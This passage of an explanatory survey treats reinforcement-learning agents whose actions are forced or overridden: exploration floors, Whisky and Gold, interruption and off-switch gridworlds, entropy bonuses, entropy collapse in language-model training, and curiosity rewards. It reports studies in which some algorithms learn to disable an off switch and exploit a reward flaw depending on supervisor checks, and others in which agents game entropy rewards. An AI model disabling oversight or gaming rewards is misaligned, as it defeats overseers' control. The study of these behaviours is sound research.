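In some tasks the loss equals this limit. Suppose an agent chooses forever between a door that gives a reward of 1 and a door that gives 0, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. One random choice loses 0.5 on average, so L and the limit are both 0.5. The best possible return is 10, and the agent gets 9.5. On the cliff the limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99, L is about 26 at the last ledge square and the limit is about 260 points, but the actual loss is a few points.

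The same limit applies to the learned policy after the designers remove the floor. An observer who knows α, γ and L can therefore calculate the largest sacrifice a past floor could have caused, assuming the agent's values are accurate. A larger sacrifice must have another cause, possibly inaccurate values. If the values are off by up to δ, the agent can lose up to another 2(1 − α)γδ/(1 − γ) while the floor is in force.

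The sacrifice can be large. Shani and colleagues tested a maze in which a narrow passage connects two halves, with a cliff below and a goal worth 1 on the far side. Three squares near the start give a tiny reward, worth about 0.01 if collected forever. With ε = 0.1, the agents explored too little to do well, so the experimenters raised ε to 0.3. With that floor, the best policy is to stay in the left half and never go for the goal. An observer might well conclude that the agent liked the left half. When the experimenters lowered ε to 0.1 in and around the passage and kept 0.3 elsewhere, the agents that took the floor into account did better, but ordinary Q-learning did not improve.

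### Lowering the floor after training

A floor can teach an agent to be overcautious, but for ε-greedy and similar floors, removing it after training doesn't make the agent perform worse. Shani and colleagues prove that if an agent has learned the best policy for a floor of α, running the same policy with any lower floor gives at least as much value in every state. By the agent's own values, its chosen action is at least as good as the average forced one, so replacing forced actions with chosen ones can't hurt.

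The gain need not grow steadily as the floor comes down. A counterexample in the paper's appendix gives the agent a choice between two rooms. The first always pays 0.8. The second pays 1 if the agent takes the right action inside and 0 otherwise. Forced actions always lead to the second room and, once inside, are always wrong. With a floor of 0.25, the second room is worth only 0.75, so the agent learns to choose the first and averages 0.7875. If the designers then lower the floor to 0.1, the average rises to 0.81, because forced moves still sometimes take the agent to the second room, which is now worth 0.9. If they remove the floor, the average falls to 0.80, because the agent never enters the second room, where it could now get 1.

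Gaussian noise, which designers often use when actions are numbers such as a steering angle, doesn't come with the same guarantee. The agent picks a value and the program adds a random amount from a bell curve. In Shani and colleagues' counterexample, reward has two peaks, at −1 and +1, with a dip between them. With a standard deviation of 1, the agent does best to aim at 0, because the noise often carries it onto one of the peaks, and its average reward is about 0.233. If the designers then remove the noise, the agent stays in the dip at 0 and gets about 0.208, although it could get about 0.287 by moving to either peak. This can happen because Gaussian noise is centred on the agent's choice, so a choice can do well only because nearby actions are good, whereas an ε-type floor forces the same actions whatever the agent chooses, so the chosen action has to be good in itself.

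In practice, removing the noise often helps anyway. Shani and colleagues trained agents to account for Gaussian noise in six simulated robot tasks, and these agents generally scored higher once the noise was turned off.

Shani and colleagues' simplest method for teaching an agent about its floor is to store the action the agent chose, even when a random draw replaced it. A standard Q-learning agent stores the action the environment received. With this change, the random moves appear as randomness in the environment, and Q-learning takes them into account. They tested the method on five Atari games in which one wrong action can suddenly end an episode. The average test score rose from about 9,000 to 12,800 in Riverraid but hardly changed in Breakout.

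### Whisky and Gold

In cliff walking, the agent's random-action rate is the same wherever it goes, but in a small task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the agent's own action changes that rate. The agent crosses a grid to reach gold worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. A flask of whisky worth 5 points is on the direct path. Drinking it raises the random-action rate to 0.9 for the rest of the run. With four actions available, the agent then makes its intended move only 32.5% of the time.

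In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gives the path around the flask in the same grid as six steps, for a return of 44. The direct path takes four steps, so if the agent could drink and then walk straight to the gold, it would earn 50 + 5 − 4 = 51.

Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an agent that extends the deep Q-network, for a million steps. It drank the whisky and got a lower return when it used the Q-learning update, but learned to walk around the whisky when they switched to the Sarsa update. They also had an A2C agent, but left it out of this test because it doesn't use ε-greedy exploration.

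"AI Safety Gridworlds" attributes the results to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Q-learning values the whisky as if the agent could then walk straight to the gold, whereas Sarsa takes into account the random moves the agent makes after drinking.

The agent that drinks the whisky keeps choosing the flask because of the extrinsic reward and a wrong assumption about its future control, although choosing it repeatedly and losing points can look like a liking for whisky. The agent values the direct path through the flask at 51 and the detour at 44. If the whisky gave no reward, the direct path would still be worth 46, so the agent would still take it.

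A detail of the training setup supports this explanation. Rainbow normally uses n-step updates, in which the target combines the next n rewards the agent received with an estimate of later rewards. Leike and colleagues set n to 1 because with n = 3 the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky. A three-step target includes rewards from some of the random actions that follow drinking it.

### Actions that someone else overrides

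A person can also replace an agent's action, for example by stopping a robot before it hits someone. Orseau and Armstrong studied this in 2016, before the gridworlds existed. They considered interruptions that temporarily put a fixed policy in control and asked whether the agent would learn to avoid them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) summarises their result: Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa called Safe Sarsa ignore such interruptions, but ordinary Sarsa doesn't.

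Leike and colleagues built a gridworld for this case too. A corridor contains a square that freezes the agent for the rest of the run with probability 0.5, and a button elsewhere disables the mechanism. Gallego gives the return as 42 for the short route without an interruption and 38 for the route through the button. A frozen agent loses 1 point per step until the 100-step limit, so ignoring the button earns (42 − 100)/2 = −29 on average. Rainbow still ignored the button, giving up an average of 67 points per run. An observer could easily take this for a strong preference for not disabling its off switch. A2C, an on-policy agent, learned to press the button.

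Rainbow's indifference depended on which action it learned from. When the mechanism replaced a move to the left with a move up, Leike and colleagues had to make sure that the agent learned from the move up. If it had learned from its intended move, being frozen would have looked like a result of going left.

### Which next action the update uses

Langlois and Everitt show that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning doesn't predict these results. They define a modified-action Markov decision process, which is an ordinary task plus a rule that turns the agent's policy into the actions that actually happen. The rule can represent a supervisor, a damaged motor, exploration noise or a drink of whisky. It can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would have done in other situations. They compare three objectives that lead to the same policy in an ordinary task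 but can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

A **reward maximisation** algorithm, such as an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward. This total includes the effects of every modification, so the best policy takes all of them into account.

The objective of Q-learning is Bellman optimality. Its target, r + γ max Q(s′, b), has no term for which actions the environment will actually carry out. Langlois and Everitt prove that the policy that meets this objective is the best one for an environment that does not modify actions.

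Sarsa pursues the **policy value** objective, which uses the value of the policy's next action. When actions can be modified, that could mean either the action the policy selects or the action that is carried out. Langlois and Everitt call the algorithm that uses the selected action virtual Sarsa and the one that uses the executed action empirical Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy because it uses the current policy's choices, but it converges to the same values as Q-learning if the agent keeps trying every action and its policy becomes greedy in the limit. Empirical Sarsa learns values that account for the chance that future actions may be modified.

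They tested all of these on slightly changed versions of the whisky and off-switch grids.

| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | best by current estimates | yes | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | intended | yes | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | executed | no | yes |
| Evolution strategy | none; compares total rewards | no | yes |

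The result for virtual Sarsa on the off-switch grid is less firm than the others because individual runs switched between strategies during training. On the whisky grid, virtual Sarsa drank the whisky even though it is on-policy, which is unexpected given the explanation by Leike and colleagues.

The same two algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky. A designer who wants an agent to accept interruptions but avoid whisky therefore has to treat interruptions and whisky differently. Langlois and Everitt suggest recording the agent's intended action when whisky changes what it does, so that the random movement counts as part of the environment and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. Shani and colleagues made the same change to how actions are recorded for Atari. This method can't be used for modifications that depend on more than the agent's choice in its current state.

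In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the agent's "intended" actions include its own ε-greedy draws, which are part of its policy, while the whisky adds further random actions from outside. A virtual Sarsa agent with a constant ε of its own would still take the detour at the cliff. If a separate program added the same random moves after the agent had chosen, virtual Sarsa would walk along the edge, even though it would make random moves just as often in training.

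### Odd behaviour without odd preferences

Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications to later actions but not to the current one, because it picks the action that would have the highest value if executed. Langlois and Everitt demonstrate this with three options that give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and a rule that makes an option less likely to be executed the more strongly the policy favours it. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa settle on the option with a reward of 1. Under the rule, that option is then executed only about 2% of the time and each of the others about 49%, for an average reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy puts most of its probability on the worst option and gets an average reward of 0.55. The three value-based agents seem to avoid reward if we look only at their executed actions, and the evolution strategy seems to avoid it if we look only at its intended actions.

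Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable policy to converge to. In one small example, an action looks best as long as the policy is less than certain to take it, but once the policy always takes it, the rule replaces it with a bad one. No policy in this example is greedy with respect to its own values. If the agent keeps switching between actions, an observer might mistake this for boredom or curiosity.

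In a third task, the agent chooses between doing a job in a simulation and doing it for real, and ends up in the other setting 10% of the time. In the simulation, it gets 0 points for completing the job and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it gets 2 and 3. When the agent enters the real setting, a supervisor first runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes it abort the real job and lose 3 points.

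Q-learning and virtual Sarsa choose reality and try to exploit the flaw in both settings. The supervisor stops them every time, and they average −2.6. Empirical Sarsa predicts that the supervisor will stop it in reality, so it chooses the simulation, exploits the flaw there and averages 0.6. The evolution strategy completes the job in simulation, exploits the flaw in reality and averages 2.7. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended in the same policy.

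The evolution strategy's agent gives up a point in the simulation to do the job properly, but it gains more than that point back in the real setting. Someone who watched only the simulation could mistake this for a preference for honest work, because the agent seems to give up reward for it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, even though they earn the least, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

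### Language models and the flask

Gallego gave two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, a text description of Whisky and Gold. The description presented the flask as an "item" worth 5 points and did not mention random actions. Each model wrote all its moves at once, so it could not adjust them after drinking.

With a fixed prompt, both models went for the flask in every run of the final round and earned about 1 point per run. Asking them to reason step by step made no difference. In another condition, each model reviewed three runs and their rewards, then wrote advice for its next attempts. After one such round, both models walked around the flask and earned 44 points or very close to it.

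The models with a fixed prompt had no memory of earlier runs, so they could not have learned what the item did. Taking it was sensible given the information they had, so the choice doesn't show whether they liked the item. Once the models could compare the rewards of whole runs, they stopped taking it, as the evolution strategy does.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four other models. The models chose one move at a time and saw only the grid, their own symbol and the available actions. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 43.8, GPT-5-mini averaged 47.9, and two versions of Qwen3-235B averaged 45.1 and 44.2. Çağatan and Zhao describe the task as nearly solved.

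If the rewards and layout match the original, a run without whisky earns at most 44, so GPT-5-mini, which averaged 47.9, must have drunk the whisky in a good share of its runs. It must also have reached the gold soon afterwards, which is very unlikely if 90% of its later moves were random, because three correct moves in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. One possible explanation is that the text version of the task did not enforce the random moves. In that case drinking was the better choice, and a model that drank in about 55% of its runs and took the six-step detour in the rest would average 47.9.

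## Entropy bonuses: when required randomness becomes part of the reward

An ε floor forces random actions on an agent without rewarding them. Designers can instead add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading out its choices. At the four doors, the two methods can produce the same visits to the empty rooms. But the bonus can also give the agent a reason to go where it has more ways to be random, even if it gives up task reward to get there.

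### Entropy and the soft value

The entropy of a policy in a given state measures how spread out its action probabilities are:

H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), with the sum over all actions a.

An agent that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. Two equally likely actions give ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and four give ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The ε-greedy agent that takes the exit in 92.5% of runs and each empty room in 2.5% has an entropy of about 0.35.

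In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes reward and entropy together:

Σ γᵗ (r + τH), with the sum over time steps t.

The weight τ sets how much a unit of entropy is worth in points. It is also the temperature of a softmax rule, as a short derivation shows. Let Q(a) be the reward for action a plus the discounted value of everything that follows, including later entropy bonuses. The value of the state is then

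V = Σ π(a) [Q(a) − τ ln π(a)].

Suppose the agent uses softmax choice, so that π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ)/Z with Z = Σ exp(Q(b)/τ). Taking logarithms gives τ ln π(a) = Q(a) − τ ln Z. The bracket therefore equals τ ln Z for every action, and

V = τ ln Σ exp(Q(b)/τ).

The softmax policy gets τ ln Z, which is the soft value. Any other policy gets less, by τ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from softmax. That divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only if they are the same.

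At the four doors with τ = 0.277, the softmax agent earns 0.925 points per run on average. Its entropy bonus adds about 0.097, for a total of 1.022. If it always took the exit, its total would be 1. Visiting the empty rooms is therefore part of its best policy, even though the visits lose points. The second room has no special value for the agent, since the other two empty rooms are worth just as much.

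### Paying for moves that do nothing

An entropy bonus and plain softmax choice look the same in a single decision. The difference appears when the agent can choose where to make its later decisions.

Suppose two closed rooms give no extrinsic reward. The first has four moves and the second has two, and every move leaves the agent in the same room. With τ = 0.1, an agent that chooses evenly in the first room earns an entropy bonus of 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.139 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant reward is worth ten times its amount per step, so staying in the first room is worth 1.39 and staying in the second is worth 0.69.

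The agent will therefore give up as much as 0.69 points to be in the first room instead of the second. It chooses between the rooms by softmax too, so its preference for the first room weakens gradually as the penalty for entering it grows. With a penalty of 0.5 points, the agent picks the first room 87% of the time. At 0.69 points it picks either room equally often, and at 0.8 points it still picks the first room 26% of the time.

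By the functional definition, this is a preference, even if the designers wanted only to keep the agent exploring.

An ε-greedy agent values both rooms at 0, whatever its ε, and would give up no reward to choose one over the other. The minimum probability it gives each action matters only where a random action does harm, such as at the edge of a cliff. If one move in the four-move room now loses 1 point, an agent with ε = 0.1 that accounts for its own random actions expects to lose 0.025 points per step there, or 0.25 in total, and prefers the room with two moves. The entropy-seeking agent almost never makes the harmful move. It values the four-move room at 1.10 for the other three moves and still prefers it.

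The preference depends on how the designers measure entropy. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) compare the ordinary measure with relative entropy. When the reference policy is uniform, relative entropy subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions, so both rooms are worth 0. The subtraction doesn't change how the agent chooses within a single state, but it removes the reason to seek out states with more actions.

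### A minimum that becomes a reward

Soft actor-critic is a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, mostly for robots and other tasks with continuous actions. Its designers found τ hard to set by hand because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in an ordinary task, but halves the relative weight of entropy in a maximum-entropy task. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) therefore has the agent maximize its extrinsic reward while keeping its average entropy at each time step at or above a minimum, H₀.

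The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price on breaking the condition. For a single decision, the problem becomes

minimize over τ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of E[r] + τ(H − H₀).

The coefficient τ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Since τH₀ doesn't depend on the policy, the agent only has to maximize E[r] + τH, which is the maximum-entropy objective. The multiplier on the minimum-entropy constraint is now the weight on an entropy reward. Haarnoja and colleagues use strong duality to show that, at the right τ, the constrained problem and the maximum-entropy problem have the same solution. They then work backwards through the time steps to extend this to whole episodes.

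At the four doors, a minimum entropy of 0.349 leads to τ = 0.277, so the agent visits each door as often as it would with ε = 0.1.

A minimum entropy matches an entropy bonus only at the current payoffs. If the exit's reward rises to 2, an agent with a fixed entropy weight soon visits the second room far less often, as does a softmax agent with a fixed temperature. An agent with a minimum entropy of 0.349 still enters the room in 2.5% of runs, and its τ doubles to 0.554. A test that raised the exit's reward would therefore not distinguish the agent with the minimum from the ε-greedy agent.

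The agent can still come to value having options, though. Haarnoja and colleagues require a minimum average entropy but let entropy differ between states, so the agent can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random where that loses little reward. If the required average is 1.0, the agent cannot meet it by staying in the room with two moves, where entropy is at most 0.69. It has to spend some of its time in the room with four moves, even if it earns fewer points there. If each state had its own minimum, the agent could not make up for low entropy in one room with higher entropy in another.

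In practice, the algorithm adjusts τ as it learns, raising it when the policy is too deterministic and lowering it when the policy is too random (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) warns that τ grows without limit if the target is unachievable. This would happen with a target of 1.0 in a task that never offers more than two actions.

Haarnoja and colleagues tested their trained agents by having them take the average action instead of a random draw. This removes the randomness from the agents' choice of actions, much as setting ε to zero does. However, the agents learned their policies from values that included the entropy reward, so they could still take a detour to a place with more options.

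### A robot that does the splits

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, separated two effects of entropy in soft actor-critic. The first, which they call the entropy cost, keeps the policy random when the algorithm updates the agent's choices in a state. The second, the entropy reward, adds to the estimated value of reaching that state. They built SACLite, which keeps only the cost, and SACZero, which also keeps the reward but subtracts its running average.

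Their simplest task is a chain of five squares. The agent starts at one end and loses 0.05 points per step until it reaches the other end, where the episode stops. It acts by picking a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers of at least 0.8 move it towards the other end. Picking uniformly at random has an entropy of about 0.69. With an entropy weight of 0.2, this earns the agent a bonus of about 0.14 per step, so each step is worth +0.09 instead of −0.05, and finishing would end the bonus.

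As expected from this arithmetic, soft actor-critic with a fixed weight hardly ever learned to finish within the 50-step limit. SACLite and SACZero did well. With an adjustable weight, soft actor-critic eventually succeeded in every episode but needed more training. When Yu and colleagues let the episode continue after the agent reached the last square, all three versions did equally well, because the bonus was then also available on that square.

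In a more natural task, a simulated two-legged robot earns points for walking forward and loses 100 if it falls. Yu and colleagues found that a robot trained with soft actor-critic sometimes did the splits and stayed there, which kept it from falling and let it collect entropy reward until the episode ran out of time. This behavior began soon after 1 million training steps and was still present at 2 million, even though the entropy reward, which was most of the reason for it, had decayed at about 1.2 million.

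SACLite performed about as well as soft actor-critic or better across a large set of other robot tasks. The two were close on four standard walking and running tasks, but SACLite was much better at some tasks that involved pushing or lifting objects. This suggests that designers can often get the benefits of randomness without making the agent value it. As with an ε floor, having many possible actions never raises the value of a state in SACLite.

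### Randomness as the whole objective

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues go to the other extreme and remove extrinsic reward altogether. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent maximizes

Σ γᵗ [α H(actions) + β H(next states)].

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. Their weights are α and β. With β = 0, this is the objective of the agent in the two closed rooms. The best policy is again a softmax, and its value again has the form α ln Σ exp(…).

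In this theory, a dead agent has only one action and one possible next state, so its future entropy is zero. An agent rewarded only for entropy can therefore get more reward by eating to stay alive.

In one simulation, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared an entropy-seeking agent with an ε-greedy agent that gets reward for food. Each agent moved through four rooms with a food source in each, and every step used up energy. ε was chosen so that both agents survived equally long. The entropy-seeking agent stored energy and travelled through all four rooms, while the ε-greedy agent spent most of its time near one food source. The entropy-seeking agent moved more randomly when it had energy to spare, and went to the food with little or no randomness when it was low. An agent with a constant ε makes random moves just as often when it is about to starve.

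The grid-world agents' roaming can't be instrumental exploration. The experimenters computed the best policy exactly from a complete description of the world, so the agents had nothing to learn from exploring.

Several other simulations repeat the comparison with ε-greedy agents:

- A mouse has to lure a cat around an obstacle to reach food. The entropy-seeking mouse circled in both directions about equally often, while about 90% of the ε-greedy mouse's circuits went clockwise.
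- A cart has to keep a pole from tipping too far. The entropy-seeking cart swung the pole from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing. An agent rewarded for staying alive kept the pole almost upright, and adding random actions did not make it much more varied.
- A simulated four-legged robot, trained with soft actor-critic and no extrinsic reward, learned to walk, jump and spin. The comparison robot stayed closer to its starting point and spent long periods without going anywhere.

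These results are good evidence that a uniform ε floor doesn't reproduce the behavior of an entropy-seeking agent, even with survival held equal. They are weaker evidence against reward-based explanations in general, because the rewards were very simple. An agent with an added novelty reward might also roam through all four rooms.

The weight on next states, β, also affects behavior. In one version of the four rooms, the agent's moves in one room had random results. Agents with a larger β spent more time there, but agents that gave more weight to the future spent less, because they could not reliably get food from inside it. In another simulation, the agent could open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time. With β equal to α, the agent almost always left it open, because the pet's position counted as part of the next state. Ramírez-Ruiz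 and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, though the agent's objective does not include the pet's welfare.

### Why training narrows a language model's choices

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. To train models on mathematics or programming, developers often have the model write several answers to each question and check them automatically. An answer's advantage is how far its score is above or below the group's average. The training algorithm raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm of this kind.

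During such training, entropy often falls close to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive that, to a first approximation, entropy falls when the model already assigns high probability to the actions with high advantages.

Suppose a model picks between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50. If training raises the likelier token to 0.9, entropy drops to 0.33. If it raises the rarer token to 0.3, entropy rises to 0.61. A model that is already fairly good at mathematics tends to give correct answers a high probability, so training mostly makes likely answers even likelier. As its answers become more alike, the model also produces fewer alternatives for training to reinforce.

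*What Broke & Why* (2026) records this loop in a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps. In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, GRPO removed nearly 90% of the model's entropy, while an algorithm that used each batch of answers for only one update removed considerably less. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the entropy collapse to tokens with positive advantages and finds that less varied training questions make it worse.

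### How developers keep entropy up

The most direct remedy is to add an entropy term to the objective, but its weight is hard to choose. Jin and colleagues explain that a large weight makes entropy rise sharply while a small one has no effect. Vocabulary size is also a problem, because a uniform push for entropy can move probability to unlikely tokens that make no sense in context (*PAEC*, 2026).

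One solution is to turn the entropy bonus on only when entropy falls below a threshold. The bonus's weight grows at each step below the threshold and shrinks at each step above it. Jin and colleagues set the threshold to the model's entropy before training. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the threshold. The reward thus enforces a minimum entropy, much as in soft actor-critic, although entropy can fall below it for a while.

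Petrenko and colleagues' method, REPO, instead changes each token's advantage by subtracting a multiple of how far the token's log-probability is above the average. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the rarer token's advantage rises by about 1.98 times the multiplier and the likelier token's falls by about 0.22 times the multiplier. A controller doubles the multiplier when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above.

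Other methods change how far an update may move each probability. GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its old value, and stops lowering it once it is 20% below. A token at 1% can therefore reach only about 1.2% before the algorithm collects new answers, while a token at 90% can reach 100%. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28%, which lets the probabilities of rare but successful tokens increase more.

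Jin and colleagues found that this change prevented collapse and increased entropy. Widening the lower limit to 28% made the collapse worse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it.

These limits don't set a minimum for entropy. Petrenko and colleagues prove that a lower limit of 20% keeps entropy from falling by more than a fifth in one round of updates, but ten rounds at that rate would remove almost 90% of it. Their variant ADAPO comes closer to setting a minimum because it raises the upper limit whenever entropy is below its starting level.

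Petrenko and colleagues show that rounding in a common 16-bit number format makes the ratio of new to old probabilities look too large on average. The ratio then reaches its upper limit too early and its lower limit too late, which reduces entropy. When they corrected the rounding and used a more precise format, entropy rose in a DAPO run that had previously collapsed. A model can therefore lose variety because of a numerical error unrelated to what its developers rewarded.

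Developers can also raise the sampling temperature while the model writes its training answers. At a temperature of 1.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.81 and 0.19. This adds variety without rewarding it, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum amount, because training can widen the gaps between the model's underlying scores until the answers vary as little as before.

| Method | Aims at a minimum entropy | Rewards randomness |
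|---|---|---|
| Entropy term with a fixed weight | no | yes |
| Entropy term that turns on below a threshold | yes | yes, below the threshold |
| REPO with its controller | yes | yes, when entropy is low |
| Higher upper limit (DAPO) | no | no |
| Adjustable upper limit (ADAPO) | yes | no |
| Higher sampling temperature | no | no |

Even methods that reward randomness usually do so one token at a time. They make an unlikely token more attractive at the current position but don't credit earlier tokens for leading to text with many possible continuations. In Yu and colleagues' terms, they impose an entropy cost, which doesn't encourage the model to steer towards open-ended topics the way a full entropy reward might.

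### Does more entropy help?

Some early results suggested that models have to use up entropy to improve. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that other researchers fitted to training runs:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is performance and a and b are constants. Performance rises as entropy falls and stops at b − a when entropy reaches zero. But the run in which Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting value kept improving on a mathematics competition, and it ended up above the run without an entropy term. Lower entropy can accompany better performance without being necessary for it.

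The relationship between entropy and accuracy also varies by task. Jin and colleagues trained models on mathematics and found that entropy's correlation with average accuracy during training was −0.89 on a programming test and +0.63 on an instruction-following test. Lower entropy also went with overconfidence, since the models gave high probabilities to wrong answers as well as right ones.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods on two model sizes and finds no stable ranking. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet the larger model trained with it still solved 71.0% of problems on a standard mathematics test. In one run of another method, which was designed to prevent collapse, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as the answers grew to the maximum length and stopped containing a final result.

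Petrenko and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they measured entropy over all of training instead of at the end. Runs with more total entropy reached higher test accuracy, especially on tasks where the model had to operate simulated apps. The effect was weaker in competition mathematics, perhaps because the model's developers had already trained it heavily on such problems. The researchers also took models trained on one of these tasks and trained them on the other. Models trained with GRPO did poorly at the second task because they had lost the variety they needed to explore it, while those trained with REPO kept exploring and learned it better.

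## Curiosity-driven agents: what an intrinsic reward does to behaviour

Designers of curiosity-driven agents write an intrinsic reward into the code, so these agents certainly have one. Their behaviour can therefore serve as a reference for agents whose rewards are unknown. This behaviour depends heavily on the reward formula. Some agents search a game for new rooms, and others can get stuck in front of a television.

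### Rewards for unfamiliar situations

The simplest method is to count. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, study agents that maximize

r = r(extrinsic) + β/√n(s, a),

where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. Other versions use 1/n, or count visits to states.

Suppose an agent at the four doors has β = 5, never acts at random and keeps its estimates up to date. The exit is worth 1 + 5/√n and each empty room is worth 5/√n, with n counted separately for each door. The exit's extra point makes little difference at first. The agent enters each empty room about 11 times in the first 130 runs, then returns less and less often, because a room can be worth more than the exit only while its bonus is above 1. It makes its 20th visit to the second room after about 1,200 runs and its 25th and last after about 59,000. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1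 would have entered that room about 1,475 times by then, at a steady rate.

Counting breaks down when situations rarely repeat. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, point out that in large tasks the agent visits most states at most once. One remedy is the pseudo-count, which works backwards from a model that gives each screen a probability. If the probability of a screen is p before the model sees it and p′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

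p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p).

If seeing a screen once more raises the model's probability estimate for it from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the estimate rises only from 0.01 to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99, because one more viewing hardly changes the estimate for a familiar screen.

A second family of methods rewards surprise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use the reward

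r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖².

Here x is the current screen, a is the action and x′ is the next screen. The function φ turns a screen into a short list of numbers, its features, and the network f predicts the features of the next screen. The reward is the sum of the squared errors. If f predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the true features are (0.5, 0.5), the agent receives 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The algorithm then trains f on what happened, so the agent usually receives less the next time the same thing happens.

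The features can be raw pixels, but these worked badly in every environment. Features from a network with fixed random weights did surprisingly well. Another option is to train φ so that a second network can infer the agent's action from two successive screens. These "inverse dynamics" features should keep what the agent can control and drop the rest.

Random network distillation doesn't predict the future at all. It uses two networks that both look at the current screen. The first, g, has random weights that never change. The second, ĝ, learns to copy the output of g on the screens the agent sees. The reward is the copying error:

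r = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖².

The error is small for screens like those in the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. The inventors tested this on handwritten digits by training ĝ mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit ĝ was trained on, the lower its error on new ones.

If ĝ learned to copy g perfectly on every possible input, there would be no bonus left to drive exploration. This didn't happen in the digit test, but *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists a similar problem over long training as a serious drawback, because the intrinsic reward disappears once the predictor has adapted well enough. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) changes the method by sampling the target's output from a normal distribution, partly so that researchers can analyse how the bonus shrinks.

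### Games without a score

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" trained curiosity-driven agents without extrinsic reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. It also hid the end of each game from them, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for instance, an agent whose only reward is 1 point for every step it stays alive reaches a high score.

The experimenters recorded the game scores without showing them to the agents. The curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games with inverse dynamics features and in 70% with random features.

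In Breakout, a player scores by hitting bricks with a ball. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. A curious agent therefore keeps the ball in play and collects points as a by-product, although an observer would probably conclude that it was playing for points.

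Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents can score well because game designers reward players for reaching new things. When novelty and points go together, an observer can't tell from a high score which one the agent is pursuing. But they don't always go together. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could score lower than random ones.

Some other results had no score for comparison. In a version of Pong with curious agents on both sides, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

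Random network distillation gave a similar result in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of traps, keys and locked doors in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Agents with no extrinsic reward found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and in one run the agent found 21. Their scores rose for a while, because an agent needs a key to reach new rooms and the game gives points for picking it up. But the scores did not stay high, because once picking up an object became familiar, the agent had no incentive to do it again.

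### Four bonuses in a playground

*Don't Do What Doesn't Matter* (Seurin, Strub and colleagues, 2021) tested four intrinsic rewards in the same "rewardless playground", a 14 by 14 grid with keys, balls and boxes in the corners. Each agent trained for a million steps with only its intrinsic reward, starting every 200-step episode in the centre.

| Agent | What earns intrinsic reward | Behaviour in the playground |
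|---|---|---|
| COUNT | rarely tried actions in each state | stayed near the centre, seldom reached the objects |
| RIDE | a large change from one observation to the next | stayed near the centre, seldom reached the objects |
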